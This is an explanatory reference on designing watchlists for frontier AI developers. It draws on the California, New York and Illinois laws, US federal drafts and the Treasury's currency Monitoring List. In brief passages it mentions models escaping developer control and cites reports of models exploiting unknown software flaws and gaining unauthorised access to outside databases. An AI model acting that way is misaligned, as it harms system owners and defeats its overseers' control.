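# Multi-criteria monitoring and watchlisting of frontier AI developers

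## What a watchlist is and how the law singles out AI developers today

Frontier developers are the organisations that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. There are few of them because a single training run requires a very large number of specialised chips and a great deal of money. Since 2025, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that apply to these companies, and members of Congress have proposed a federal one. The laws target rare but very large harms, in which a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than a billion dollars of damage. They cover incidents where a model helps someone make a weapon of mass destruction, commits a serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escapes its developer's control.

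An authority that wants to prevent such harms has to decide which organisations to examine first, and a watchlist is one way to do this. A watchlist is a list of organisations that get closer scrutiny because of observable signs, without a finding of wrongdoing. Each sign is an indicator, a measurable fact about an organisation that counts towards listing it. A listing rule combines the values of several indicators into a decision to list. Finance ministries and other authorities already use such lists.

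No government is known to keep a watchlist of AI developers under that name. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares nine American, European and industry frameworks and finds that the same measures recur: a published safety framework, risk assessment, mitigation, security and incident reports. A list of developers who deserve closer scrutiny is not among them, so any design for an AI watchlist has to borrow from elsewhere.

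Before these laws existed, Whittlestone and Clark (2021), in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, urged governments to build their own capacity to measure AI systems continuously, because convening experts whenever a problem came up was too slow. Most of their proposal is about tracking the technology, including which capabilities are advancing, where companies deploy them, and what harm results. One suggested pilot project is closer to a watchlist. It would track each actor's share of talent, computing resources and data so that policymakers could tell which actors they will need to regulate.

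### A watchlist and its neighbours

Governments can single out a company in several ways that are easy to confuse. To tell them apart, it helps to ask who is listed, on what evidence, and with what consequence.

| Instrument | Who is on it | On what evidence | With what consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Everyone past a fixed value | A measured quantity, such as revenue | Legal duties apply automatically |
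| Register | Members of a defined class who have filed | The company's own filing | The authority knows who they are and how to reach them |
| Licence | Applicants whom the authority has approved | Proof that they meet a standard | Permission to operate, which the authority can withdraw |
| Blacklist | Organisations the authority has judged culpable or dangerous | A finding against the organisation | Loss of trade, funds or market access |
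| Watchlist | Organisations whose indicators satisfy the listing rule | Several observable signs, no finding | Closer scrutiny while the listing lasts |

The difference between a watchlist and a threshold law is the least obvious, since a watchlist will usually include thresholds. For example, a listing rule might count a developer's revenue only above some figure. But a developer that crosses the threshold in a threshold law takes on the full set of duties, while crossing one threshold in a listing rule with several indicators may not be enough to put it on the list.

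A watchlist differs from a blacklist mostly in how much harm a mistake does. Blacklisting an innocent company seriously damages it, so the regulator needs strong evidence. If the regulator only watches the company, a mistake wastes some staff time and causes some annoyance, so it can act on signs that would never support a fine. This lower standard is justified only while being listed has light consequences. If investors or customers start to treat a listing as proof of wrongdoing, the regulator needs stronger evidence.

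Nobody in the United States licenses frontier developers, though OpenAI called for licensing of powerful models in 2023, as CSIS recalls.

### Training compute

All the American laws begin with training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. It is counted in FLOP (floating-point operations, which are sums and products of numbers with a fractional part). This total is often confused with the speed of a chip, which is measured in FLOP per second.

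There are two common ways to estimate how many operations it takes to train a model. The first uses the size of the model and its training text. The usual kind of language model takes roughly six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) and each token (a word or piece of a word in the training text). Two of the six run the text through the model, and the other four work out how to adjust the parameters. Training a model with a trillion parameters on 17 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13 operations, which is just over 10^26. The second uses the number of chips, their speed and how long they run. If 100,000 chips can each do 10^15 operations per second, and the developer keeps them 40 per cent busy, they pass 10^26 operations in thirty days.

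Lawmakers like compute as a measure for practical reasons, and California's wrote theirs into the state's frontier law, SB 53. The law, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces from the official source, requires the state's Department of Technology to review its definitions every year. The department must consider whether a developer can tell before training begins that the law will cover it, how complicated the determination is, and whether outsiders can verify it. Compute does well on the first two criteria because a company books its chips before it uses them and the test is one number.

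Compute also gives some indication of what a model will be able to do. Whittlestone and Clark pointed to research on "scaling laws", the regular way in which performance improves as developers add computing power and data, as a rough guide to systems that nobody has built yet. Compute can therefore serve as a proxy, or indirect indicator, for dangerous capability, which one cannot observe directly.

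The measure is hard for outsiders to verify. Using estimates by the research group Epoch AI, CSIS counted three models above 10^26 FLOP in May 2026: xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. About fifteen more lay between 10^25 and 10^26. CSIS inferred that California's stricter tier would in practice cover two companies. But New York's law uses the same thresholds, and The Paypers (2026) names Anthropic as well as OpenAI among the developers that must register under it. The most likely explanation is that the public count is a minimum, because it includes only models whose compute outsiders can estimate with some confidence. A commentary on JD Supra, a legal analysis site, also notes that few companies have publicly disclosed crossing the threshold.

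### Whom the laws cover

SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, defines a frontier model as a foundation model (one trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks) that took more than 10^26 operations to train. The total includes compute the developer later uses for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes. Anyone who has trained or begun to train such a model is a frontier developer. A frontier developer is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates had combined revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

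A developer's tier determines how much it must do. According to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), every frontier developer must publish a transparency report with each new model, report critical safety incidents and protect whistleblowers. Only large frontier developers must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally.

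California's law uses compute as a rough proxy for danger and revenue as a rough proxy for whether a developer can afford to comply. The legislature wanted the large tier to cover "well-resourced" developers, and in its findings, as copied in AGORA, it referred to sparing smaller companies behind the frontier. Revenue is a weak indicator of risk, though. A laboratory funded by investors, with no sales, could train a model with ten times the threshold compute and still not be required by California to have a risk framework.

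New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature's amended text repeats California's two thresholds almost word for word. It covers models developed, deployed or operated even partly in New York, wherever the company is based, but exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The larger difference is that large frontier developers must register with DIGIT, a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. According to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026), the registration portal is already open, and developers must register by the day the law takes effect.

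Illinois followed in early July 2026 with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. Its definitions and thresholds closely track those of the other two states, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Its main addition is a requirement that large developers hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance, which *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes as the first such requirement in any state law. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audit requirement on 1 January 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

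Federal legislation is so far only proposed, though a June 2026 executive order covers voluntary testing before release. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) compares it with the state laws. The draft keeps the 10^26 threshold and largely keeps the definition of a large frontier developer, but it counts a company as a frontier developer only if it has at least $50 million in revenue. A company below that floor would have no obligations under these rules, not even to report incidents, however much compute it used. The draft omits the registers that New York and Illinois have. It would require large developers to be audited by independent organisations with a federal licence, but the developers themselves would not need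 one. For three years, it would also bar states from specifically regulating model development, which would affect most of the state provisions described above.

The sponsors have since split the draft into separate bills. The frontier rules went into the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) dates to 23 July. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that in mid-September the bill was waiting in the House Energy and Commerce Committee and that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November. The bill's tiers differ from the draft's. The *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office puts a developer in the large tier if it has more than $50 million in revenue and spends at least $1 billion on AI development, and in a "very large" tier above $5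 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. Because the test now includes spending, a company that earns little but spends heavily on AI development escapes these tiers less easily, though one with no revenue still does.

The American rules already use more than one threshold, but all of them measure size, and a company must exceed every one before the stricter duties apply. How a company behaves does not affect its tier. The European Union leaves more room for judgement, since its AI Office can designate a model below the EU's compute threshold, formally placing it in the regulated class.

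### Does New York's register watch anyone?

The New York register looks more like a watchlist than anything else now in law. It will be an official, public list of frontier developers, kept by an AI safety office.

The list consists of large frontier developers that have filed a disclosure statement, and the evidence for each entry is what the developer puts in that statement. The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) requires the company's names, its addresses, its principal owners and three contact persons. For a privately held company, owners means anyone with a stake of five per cent or more, now or in the past five years. The statement doesn't have to include anything about the model, its capabilities or the company's safety record. The company renews it every two years, or sooner if ownership of the model changes hands or the information changes materially.

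The consequences of being on the list are slight too. The office publishes the company's name, and the company pays a share of the cost of administering the law. The register resembles a licence in one respect, because no large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current filing. But a developer gets on the list by filling in the form and paying, and the clause contains no safety test.

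New York arguably watches its developers anyway. The rest of the act requires large developers to send the office summaries of their internal risk assessments every three months, and the office can require further reporting by regulation. The National Law Review reports that the state's Attorney General announced an AI enforcement unit in November 2026. A new state research centre at Binghamton University will have 80 researchers testing AI systems, according to CBS News' *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research*. These measures are real oversight, but Engadget notes in *New York will independently test AI models* that the centre can study only what companies disclose publicly, which leaves out unreleased models.

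The reporting duties do not depend on the register, however. They apply equally to every company over the thresholds, whether or not it has filed. A company's presence on the register gives DIGIT no reason to scrutinize it more than any other listed company. New York therefore has a register and rules for a class of companies, but not a watchlist.

The register also omits any developer that ignores the law and never files. A regulator would want to know about such a developer, and a watchlist should include it. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day on top of any unpaid assessment. Over a year this comes to $365,000, less than a tenth of one per cent of the minimum revenue for the large tier. The Paypers reports that a state spokesperson declined to explain how the state would enforce the law against companies that fail to register.

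Still, the register would be a decent foundation for a watchlist. It records who owns each large developer and whom to contact, and the office's rule-making power might allow it to collect further indicators. Nobody has tested whether that power would also allow it to rank developers by those indicators.

### The case for a watchlist

The argument for adding a watchlist to these laws rests on three premises: single thresholds misclassify some developers, regulators have too little capacity to examine every developer closely, and signs of trouble are visible before the harm is. If all three are true, it makes sense for regulators to use several signs at once to decide which developers to examine closely. The argument is much weaker if any premise is false.

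A threshold for singling out developers can miss one that needs scrutiny (a false negative) or cover one that does not (a false positive). The California legislature acknowledged the risk of false negatives in the act itself, finding that models from smaller companies, or from companies behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation. Governor Gavin Newsom raised the same concern in 2024 when he vetoed SB 1047, an earlier and stricter bill. CSIS quotes his warning that smaller, specialised models could turn out as dangerous as the ones the bill targeted.

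It is hard to adjust the legal threshold so that it covers small but powerful models. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released its cheap and capable R1 model in January 2025, a version of the RAISE Act covered distilled models, which are small models that learn from the outputs of larger ones. That clause, which the final text leaves out, would have missed small, powerful models made in other ways. A pending Michigan bill uses spending thresholds instead. It covers developers that spend more than $5 million on compute for a model and more than $100 million on all their models within a year. CSIS interprets this as an attempt to cover cases like R1.

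The 10^26 FLOP threshold will produce false positives over time. The JD Supra commentary cites a projection of about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. If the most capable models are trained with 10^27 FLOP or more by then, many of those 200 will be unremarkable.

Legislatures can move the compute threshold, and California has ordered a yearly review for that purpose, but moving it reduces one kind of error by increasing the other. Raising it excludes more small but dangerous models, while lowering it brings in more harmless ones. Only further information about the developer can reduce both errors together. Using that information makes the law less predictable, because a company can work out in advance whether it will pass 10^26 operations but would find it much harder to work out whether five indicators will put it on a list. This counts against a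 watchlist under California's criteria, which call for early, simple and verifiable definitions. There is good evidence that thresholds misclassify, but a watchlist improves on them only if combining several indicators leads to fewer mistakes, and each added indicator is another way to list a developer in error.

Regulators have limited capacity to scrutinize AI developers, as New York's experience so far shows. Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, reported on DIGIT's first full-time employee on 21 September 2026, a little over three months before the office has to administer the law. The Ukrainian news site Finance.ua, in *Нью-Йорк посилює контроль за ШІ*, reports that the state budgeted $10.4 million for staff and computer systems to carry out the act, and that it had not said how large the office would become.

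But whether staff time is scarce depends on the number of companies. If only five or six developers are over the thresholds, even a small office can get to know each of them, and a list that picks out two of the six saves hardly any work. A watchlist is more useful when there are many developers to follow, either because many more pass 10^26 or because the regulator also wants to track the larger group below it. The projection on JD Supra suggests that the number will grow, though it counts models, and one company may train many. A list saves work only if staff spend their hours differently because of it, which depends on who reads the file, what they may ask for, and what they stop doing to make time.

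**Early signs are visible.** The evidence is most mixed on this point. Whittlestone and Clark were optimistic. They argued that the AI sector constantly produces measurements, such as papers, benchmark results and open-source releases, and that the technologies then troubling governments had spent more than a decade in research before reaching the public. On that view, an attentive government would have had years of warning.

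Under their proposal, however, governments would examine only what is commercially available and would not seek privileged access to company information. That was reasonable in 2021, when the systems in question were face recognition and deepfakes that anyone could buy and test. This limit fits the present laws poorly, because some of the risks they address come from unreleased models that a company uses for its own work.

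The state laws go somewhat beyond that restriction by requiring developers to report. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, treats the law mainly as a way to generate evidence. Companies design and disclose their own risk practices, government bodies check the claims, and later policy builds on what they learn. According to the report, California still has to decide which companies such policies should cover. The report also notes that some once hypothetical hazards are now documented, including models that exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases.

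Incidents of that sort are fairly late signs, so a watchlist needs earlier indicators. It needs them for companies both above and below the thresholds, and the law requires no reports from those below. It is also unclear whether the signs an outsider can pick up, such as a new data centre or a thin safety report, distinguish a reckless developer from one that is merely large or secretive. How far the premise holds depends on what regulators can see and on which data nobody collects.

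## The US Treasury's currency Monitoring List as a working example

The US Treasury monitors America's main trading partners for currency manipulation and uses a multi-criteria watchlist to decide which to examine closely. A central bank manipulates its currency when it buys foreign currency to keep its own cheap, so that the country's exports undercut foreign competitors. But central banks also buy foreign currency for ordinary reasons, such as calming a market panic, and the purchases look much the same from outside.

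Two laws govern Treasury's monitoring. Under the Omnibus Trade and Competitiveness Act of 1988, Treasury must consider whether any country manipulates its exchange rate against the dollar to prevent trade imbalances from correcting or to gain an unfair advantage in trade. The Trade Facilitation and Trade Enforcement Act of 2015 added three criteria based on trade balances and currency purchases, which apply regardless of a country's intent. Congress chose these criteria but let Treasury set the numerical thresholds. Treasury applies both laws to the 20 largest US trading partners, which account for about 78 per cent of US trade, and is supposed to report to Congress twice a year. The latest report is the U.S. Treasury's *Macroeconomic and Foreign Exchange Policies of Major Trading Partners* (2026), published in July.

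### The criteria and the listing rule

| Criterion | Current threshold | Threshold before December 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Significant trade surplus with the United States | At least $15 billion a year in goods and services | At least $20 billion a year in goods |
| Material current account surplus | At least 3% of GDP | At least 2% of GDP |
| Persistent, one-sided intervention | Net purchases of foreign currency in at least 8 of 12 months, totalling at least 2% of GDP | The same total, in at least 6 of 12 months |

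The current account is a country's balance with the whole world, counting investment income and transfers as well as trade. In the December 2021 edition, the U.S. Treasury explained that it wanted to include services and to avoid flagging central banks that intervene only to soften a short shock. It also added an alternative current account test, based on its own model of how large each country's surplus should be. Its 2025 and 2026 definitions omit that test and keep the 3 per cent threshold.

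An economy that meets any two of the three criteria goes on the Monitoring List, and Treasury evaluates it separately in the report. If an economy meets all three, Treasury conducts an "enhanced analysis" and opens talks in which it urges the government to draw up a plan with specific steps. A listed economy stays on the list for at least two consecutive reports so that Treasury can see whether an improvement lasts.

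In the April 2021 edition, the US Treasury said it would also add and keep on the list any major trading partner with a large and disproportionate share of the overall US trade deficit, even if that partner had not met two criteria. It did not set a numerical threshold for that share. The rule may since have lapsed, because Treasury's descriptions of the list in June 2025 and in 2026 omit it. Mexico had the largest surplus with the United States in the July 2026 figures, at $189 billion, but it met no other criterion and was not on the list.

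### Switzerland on and off the list

| Report | Criteria met | Treatment of Switzerland |
|---|---|---|
| December 2020 | 3 | Enhanced analysis, and designation as a manipulator |
| April 2021 | 3 | Enhanced analysis, designation dropped |
| December 2021 | 2 | Monitoring List |
| June 2022 | 3 | Enhanced analysis |
| November 2022 | 3 | Enhanced analysis |
| June 2023 | 1 | Monitoring List |
| November 2023 | 1 | Removed |
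| June 2025 | 2 | Monitoring List |
| January 2026 | 2 | Monitoring List |
| July 2026 | 1 | Monitoring List, with removal due if the next count is also below two |

Switzerland went from meeting three criteria to two in the December 2021 report, when Treasury began to count services in the trade surplus. The United States sells more services to Switzerland than it buys, so the new measure shrank the Swiss surplus. That change may explain the drop better than anything the Swiss did. Switzerland met three criteria again in the next report.

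Switzerland's exit from the list shows how the two-report minimum works. Switzerland met all three criteria in the U.S. Treasury's press release of November 2022 but only one in that of June 2023. Treasury kept it on the list because it had met at least two in the previous report, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Seven Countries Remain on Currency Monitoring List but No Manipulation Found*. Switzerland again met only one in the following report, and Treasury removed it together with South Korea, as the firm reported in *Six Countries Remain on Currency Monitoring List but No Manipulation Found*. An economy therefore has to meet fewer than two criteria in two consecutive reports to leave the list. Similarly, Treasury continued the deeper analysis that follows from meeting all three criteria until Switzerland had met fewer than three in two consecutive reports.

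Switzerland returned to the list in June 2025 because the U.S. Treasury put its 2024 surplus with the United States at $17 billion, just over the threshold. Both 2026 editions give $9 billion for the same year, presumably because statisticians had revised the trade data. With the later figure, Switzerland would have met only one criterion in June 2025 and stayed off the list.

Switzerland would have joined the list six months later anyway, because of gold. Swiss refineries supply a third of the world's refined gold, and American issuers of gold-backed financial products import more of it when investors are nervous. In the January 2026 edition, the U.S. Treasury reported that the Swiss surplus had jumped to $46 billion, mainly because of these shipments. The gold then flowed back, and the surplus for 2025 as a whole was $2 billion. None of this had much to do with the exchange rate. The Swiss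 central bank's currency purchases came to 0.7 per cent of GDP in the January figures, about a third of the threshold. Treasury had in effect listed Switzerland by mistake, but this did little harm because the main consequence of being listed was a chapter in the report.

### Judging purpose separately from conduct

Meeting the 2015 criteria can put an economy under scrutiny, but Treasury can label it a manipulator only after reaching a conclusion about its purpose under the 1988 Act. In making that judgment, Treasury may consider almost anything relevant, including capital controls, monetary policy, and trading by bodies close to the government.

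In December 2020 Treasury concluded that Switzerland and Vietnam were both currency manipulators. It judged that each country managed its currency at least partly to prevent trade imbalances from adjusting, and that Vietnam also did so to gain an unfair advantage (U.S. Treasury, *Treasury Releases Report on Macroeconomic and Foreign Exchange Policies*, 2020). Four months later, under a new administration, both countries again met all three criteria, but Treasury found insufficient evidence of either purpose. CSIS's *No Currency Manipulators in Biden's First FX Report* calls this a reversal. Treasury attributed the change to its talks with the two governments, further analysis and newer data. The review period had also moved forward by six months. An outsider cannot tell how much each of these factors, or the change of administration, mattered.

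Switzerland is a difficult case because its central bank's purchases of foreign currency could have been meant either to raise inflation or to gain a trade advantage. Investors buy Swiss francs in a crisis, and a rising franc makes imports cheaper, which for years helped keep inflation below the bank's target. Buying foreign currency pushes the franc back down, which helps raise inflation but also makes Swiss exports cheaper abroad. More precise data on the size and timing of the purchases would not show which effect the bank wanted.

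Treasury continued its talks with the two countries after dropping the label, because the talks depended on the 2015 criteria. The Dutch bank ING, in *Three takeaways from the Treasury's April FX Report* (2021), judged that the practical implications had not changed. In July 2021 Vietnam's central bank reached an agreement with Treasury on its currency practices, although Treasury had no standing finding that Vietnam had meant to manipulate its currency.

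Treasury can also designate an economy that does not meet the three criteria, as it did with China in August 2019 using the 1988 Act alone, according to the Japanese research institute IIMA. Treasury withdrew the designation in its next report, in January 2020, after Beijing agreed to the currency chapters of a trade deal. Designations are rare, and before December 2020 Treasury had designated only China, Japan and Taiwan, according to Faegre Drinker's *Treasury Department Names Vietnam and Switzerland Currency Manipulators* (2020).

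### What Treasury does when data are missing

Treasury needs to know how much foreign currency each government buys, but some governments do not publish this. Thailand, Vietnam and Malaysia published no figures for 2025 but gave Treasury their totals privately, while China neither published its figures nor gave them to Treasury.

Treasury's staff therefore estimate China's purchases from two proxies, which pointed in opposite directions for 2025. The foreign exchange assets on the central bank's books implied that China had sold $105 billion, while data on banks' currency dealings with their customers implied that it had bought $323 billion. The central bank's books leave out anything that state-owned banks do on its behalf. The bank data include those transactions, but also ordinary business, such as exporters changing dollars into yuan.

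The choice of proxy matters because China already met the other two criteria in July 2026. The bank data showed persistent buying of foreign currency, worth 1.7 per cent of GDP. About $60 billion more would have taken China past 2 per cent, and so to meeting all three criteria on that measure, whereas on the central bank's figures it was far from meeting the third criterion.

Treasury has responded by making secrecy count against an economy. It warned in 2025 and again in 2026 that China's lack of transparency would not prevent a designation if the available evidence pointed to intervention. In January 2026 it added a general rule that economies with missing or incomplete data get no benefit of the doubt. Secrecy may already have kept China on the list. Malay Mail (2024) reports that Treasury cited China's failure to publish its interventions when it retained China in November 2024. China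 also stayed on the list in June 2025 despite meeting only one criterion, its surplus with the United States, but that may have been because of the surplus's size, $264 billion, rather than secrecy.

So far China has faced no consequence beyond staying on the list. Bloomberg's *US Treasury Calls Out China for Lack of Transparency on Currency* (2026) describes a June letter from two senators, one from each party, accusing China of deliberately holding its currency down. It also cites Barclays strategists who said in May that Chinese state banks were intervening aggressively. In July, Treasury still made no finding of manipulation. China's central bank denies seeking any trade advantage through the exchange rate, and The Korea Times' *China has no need or intention to weaken yuan for trade edge* (2026) reports that the bank will give the International Monetary Fund more foreign exchange data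 from 2027.

### Criticisms and the changes of 2025 and 2026

With fixed thresholds, a small difference in a country's figures can make a large difference to how many criteria it meets. Thailand joined the list in January 2026 with a current account surplus of 3.8 per cent of GDP and a $54 billion surplus with the United States. By July its surplus with the United States had grown to $72 billion, and its currency purchases had doubled from 0.9 to 1.8 per cent of GDP, spread over enough months to count as persistent. But its current account surplus had fallen to 2.8 per cent, so Thailand met only one criterion, down from two, and is on course to leave the list. If the current account surplus and the purchases had each been 0.2 percentage points higher, it would have met all three.

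Counting criteria can also put economies on the list that have not intervened in currency markets. In July 2026, China, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Vietnam, Germany and Ireland each met two criteria. All seven qualified on their two trade balances, and none of the 20 economies under review met the intervention criterion. Germany and Ireland use the euro, and the European Central Bank has not intervened in currency markets since 2011. Ireland's surplus comes largely from multinational drug companies.

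A regulator that controls the timing of its reviews can influence the results for political reasons without changing a threshold. Treasury skipped the report that would have covered calendar year 2019, according to ING. The bank estimated that Vietnam, Thailand and Taiwan would have met all three criteria that year and that Switzerland would have narrowly missed. The next report covered July 2019 to June 2020 and named Vietnam and Switzerland. Treasury blamed the skipped report on the pandemic, which is plausible. The January 2026 report was also late, having been due in November, according to Reuters' *US Treasury strengthens currency monitoring criteria, but finds no manipulation*. A late report also lengthens every listed economy's minimum stay on the list, which is two reports.

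Treasury has responded most fully to the criticism about disguised intervention. A government can hold its currency down without its central bank buying foreign currency, by having a state pension fund buy foreign assets or by restricting the money that foreigners bring in. Treasury announced in June 2025 that it would look for such methods, and explained how in January 2026. It now examines state investment funds, capital controls, and central banks' positions in forward and swap markets, where they can trade currency less visibly. It also checks whether a central bank resists a falling currency as readily as a rising one. Treasury said it would not apply this check mechanically, which partly answers the complaint about thresholds.

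A case from Taiwan shows why the wider search is both necessary and difficult. In December 2025 Taiwan's financial regulator changed its accounting rules so that life insurers, which hold over $700 billion in foreign assets, could spend less on hedging against currency swings. Hedging normally creates demand for Taiwan dollars, so less of it may reduce upward pressure on the currency. The regulator said it made the change because of the cost to insurers. Treasury discussed the change in its July report, though the three criteria would not have detected it.

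After a designation, Treasury may now also recommend that the US Trade Representative open an investigation under Section 301, a trade law that can lead to tariffs. The political criticism is more serious now that Treasury uses more judgement and a designation can have heavier consequences. Treasury has offered little in response beyond an official's assurance to Reuters that the new checks do not single out any country.

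### What carries over to AI developers

The comparison here is this reference's own, since Treasury designed its list for economies and has never proposed it for companies.

Treasury's separation of conduct from purpose is the feature that would transfer best to AI regulation. A regulator could examine a developer more closely because of what it does, and leave the question of recklessness or deceit to a separate procedure with a higher standard of proof. Treasury was able to keep negotiating with Vietnam after it could no longer support its finding about the country's purpose, whereas a regulator that had to prove bad intent before asking questions would have had to stop.

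The July 2026 list also shows a risk in choosing indicators. Suppose an AI regulator used training compute, revenue and one indicator of conduct, such as releasing models before finishing safety tests, and listed any developer that met two. Every large developer would qualify on size alone, whatever its conduct, just as seven economies qualified on their trade balances. Requiring developers to meet at least one conduct indicator would avoid this, but Treasury's simple count does not settle how to combine that requirement with the other indicators.

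Treasury's handling of missing data is worth copying in part. A regulator could estimate what a developer will not disclose, publish the method, and give the developer no benefit of the doubt. It could also accept figures in confidence, as Treasury does from Thailand, which would suit companies with trade secrets. Thailand and Vietnam have since promised in joint statements to publish their currency interventions. The statements followed talks that Treasury began in 2025 with economies regularly on the list, but those talks were part of a wider trade policy, so the promises cannot be credited to the list alone. Estimation also requires some related data. An outsider can estimate compute from chips and running time, but has no comparable figure that would reveal whether a company had quietly dropped a safety test.

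Other features of the Treasury's list fit AI poorly. American statisticians record trade with Switzerland from their own side, so the Swiss cannot hide their surplus, but much of what matters about a developer is known only to the developer. Treasury's data are also old by the time it acts on them. The July 2026 report covers the year to December 2025, a delay that is tolerable for trade imbalances that build up over years but would be too long for a company that can train and release a model within that time. Developers, unlike economies, can merge, move abroad or shift their activity to a new subsidiary to stay under a threshold. Finally, a country can partly recover the jobs and sales it loses when Treasury misses a manipulator, while the AI laws are meant to prevent deaths on a large scale. This is a reason to list developers on weaker evidence than Treasury requires.

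Legal power would be an AI regulator's one advantage over Treasury. Treasury can only urge a foreign government to change its policy or disclose its records, but a regulator can order a company within its jurisdiction to hand over documents.

Treasury's experience is little help in judging whether such a list finds the right targets. Measuring the list's accuracy would require comparing the economies on it with those that actually manipulated their currencies, and there is no agreed record of which ones did. Treasury withdrew each of its last three designations, of China, Switzerland and Vietnam, in the report that followed.

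## Indicators of scale: compute, money, capability and reach

The US Treasury narrows its review to America's 20 largest trading partners before it applies any criteria. A regulator of AI developers needs to narrow its review in a similar way, and could use six indicators to do so: training compute, total compute use, spending on AI research, revenue, the measured capability of a developer's models, and the number of people or systems that rely on them. These indicators help identify which developers are important enough to watch, but they don't measure how careful a developer is.

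Governor Newsom asked for expert advice on AI rules in the month he vetoed SB 1047. The resulting *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends asking when an indicator's value first becomes known, how hard it is to measure, and whether outsiders can check it. California later added similar tests to SB 53's yearly review.

| Indicator | What it stands for | When it becomes known | How to measure it | How it fails |
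|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | The capability of one model | Before training, as an estimate | Model size and data, or chips and running time | Leaves out experiments and the compute used to answer users |
| Total compute used | Capacity to experiment, train and serve customers | Before training, and at any time after | Electrical power, or spending on cloud services | Rises with sales as well as research, and is hard to separate from a parent company's |
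| AI research spending | Effort put into better models | Before training if plans count, otherwise after the year ends | Company accounts | Misses developers that catch up cheaply |
| Revenue | Ability to pay for compliance | Usually after release | Company accounts | Zero for a laboratory without products |
| Measured capability | What a model can do | After training, and for outsiders usually after release | Benchmarks and expert tests | Comes late and depends on the test |
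| Users and dependent systems | How far a failure would spread | After release | Counts of accounts and business customers | Misses internal use and downloaded copies |

### Training compute

A fixed compute threshold becomes less selective as training runs grow. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by 2027 and over 200 by 2030, the figures cited on JD Supra. Epoch first projected each year's largest training run from investment, chip prices and the length of runs. It then estimated how the compute of that year's other models would be distributed below that maximum, based on the pattern since 2010, and counted the models above the threshold.

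The number of models above the threshold depends heavily on investment. In the median case, the largest cluster of chips costs $200 billion by 2030. If investment stalls at about $30 billion, roughly 10 models pass the threshold by 2027 and 61 by 2030. If it reaches $1 trillion, the figures are 80 and 528. Epoch counted only "notable" models, meaning publicly known ones that are state of the art, highly cited or otherwise significant. It also counted each new training run once, however many versions the developer later made from it, so a law that treated every version as a separate model would cover more. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median of 81 models by the end of 2028, but it uses the same Epoch dataset, so it is not an independent check.

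So far the public record has fallen short of the projection. Epoch expected about 10 models by 2026, whereas CSIS found only three in Epoch's estimates in May of that year. The largest known run, for Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 operations, according to Epoch AI. Secrecy probably explains part of the gap. Companies may also be using their chips differently. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that they put a great deal of compute into experiments to find better training methods. It adds that Grok 4 did not seem markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5, although xAI had pretrained it on more data than any other model. (Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns to predict text.)

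Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts longer-term growth for frontier language models at fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a legislature would have to raise its threshold tenfold about every 17 months to keep it equally close to the frontier.

### How developers can lower the count

A developer can reduce the compute it reports without making its model less capable, for example by distilling from a stronger "teacher" model. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) gives the example of DeepSeek's V3. DeepSeek reported direct development costs of less than $6 million, but this figure left out the cost of R1, another DeepSeek model from which V3 had learned. The case is complicated because DeepSeek also built R1 on top of V3, and Epoch counts the two as one model.

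Casper and his co-authors would close this gap by counting everything a developer spends on a project, including teacher models, machine-generated data and versions it tried and dropped. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would leave out dropped versions and repeated computation. The two rules can give very different totals. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, of which 9.6 per cent went on the final runs for released models. The figure was 12.3 per cent at Z.ai and 22.6 per cent at MiniMax, two smaller Chinese companies that had to publish accounts when they went public. These are shares of spending, and experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs do, so final runs probably make up a larger share of operations. Even under the broader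 rule, not all of a company's research would count towards any one model.

The broader rule works less well when another developer owns the teacher model. Casper and colleagues count only the compute a developer directly incurs, which would include queries to a rival's model but not the rival's training run. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from its Claude models. Suppose each exchange ran to 4,000 tokens and the model had a trillion parameters. At two operations per parameter per token, processing all the exchanges would take about 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the American threshold.

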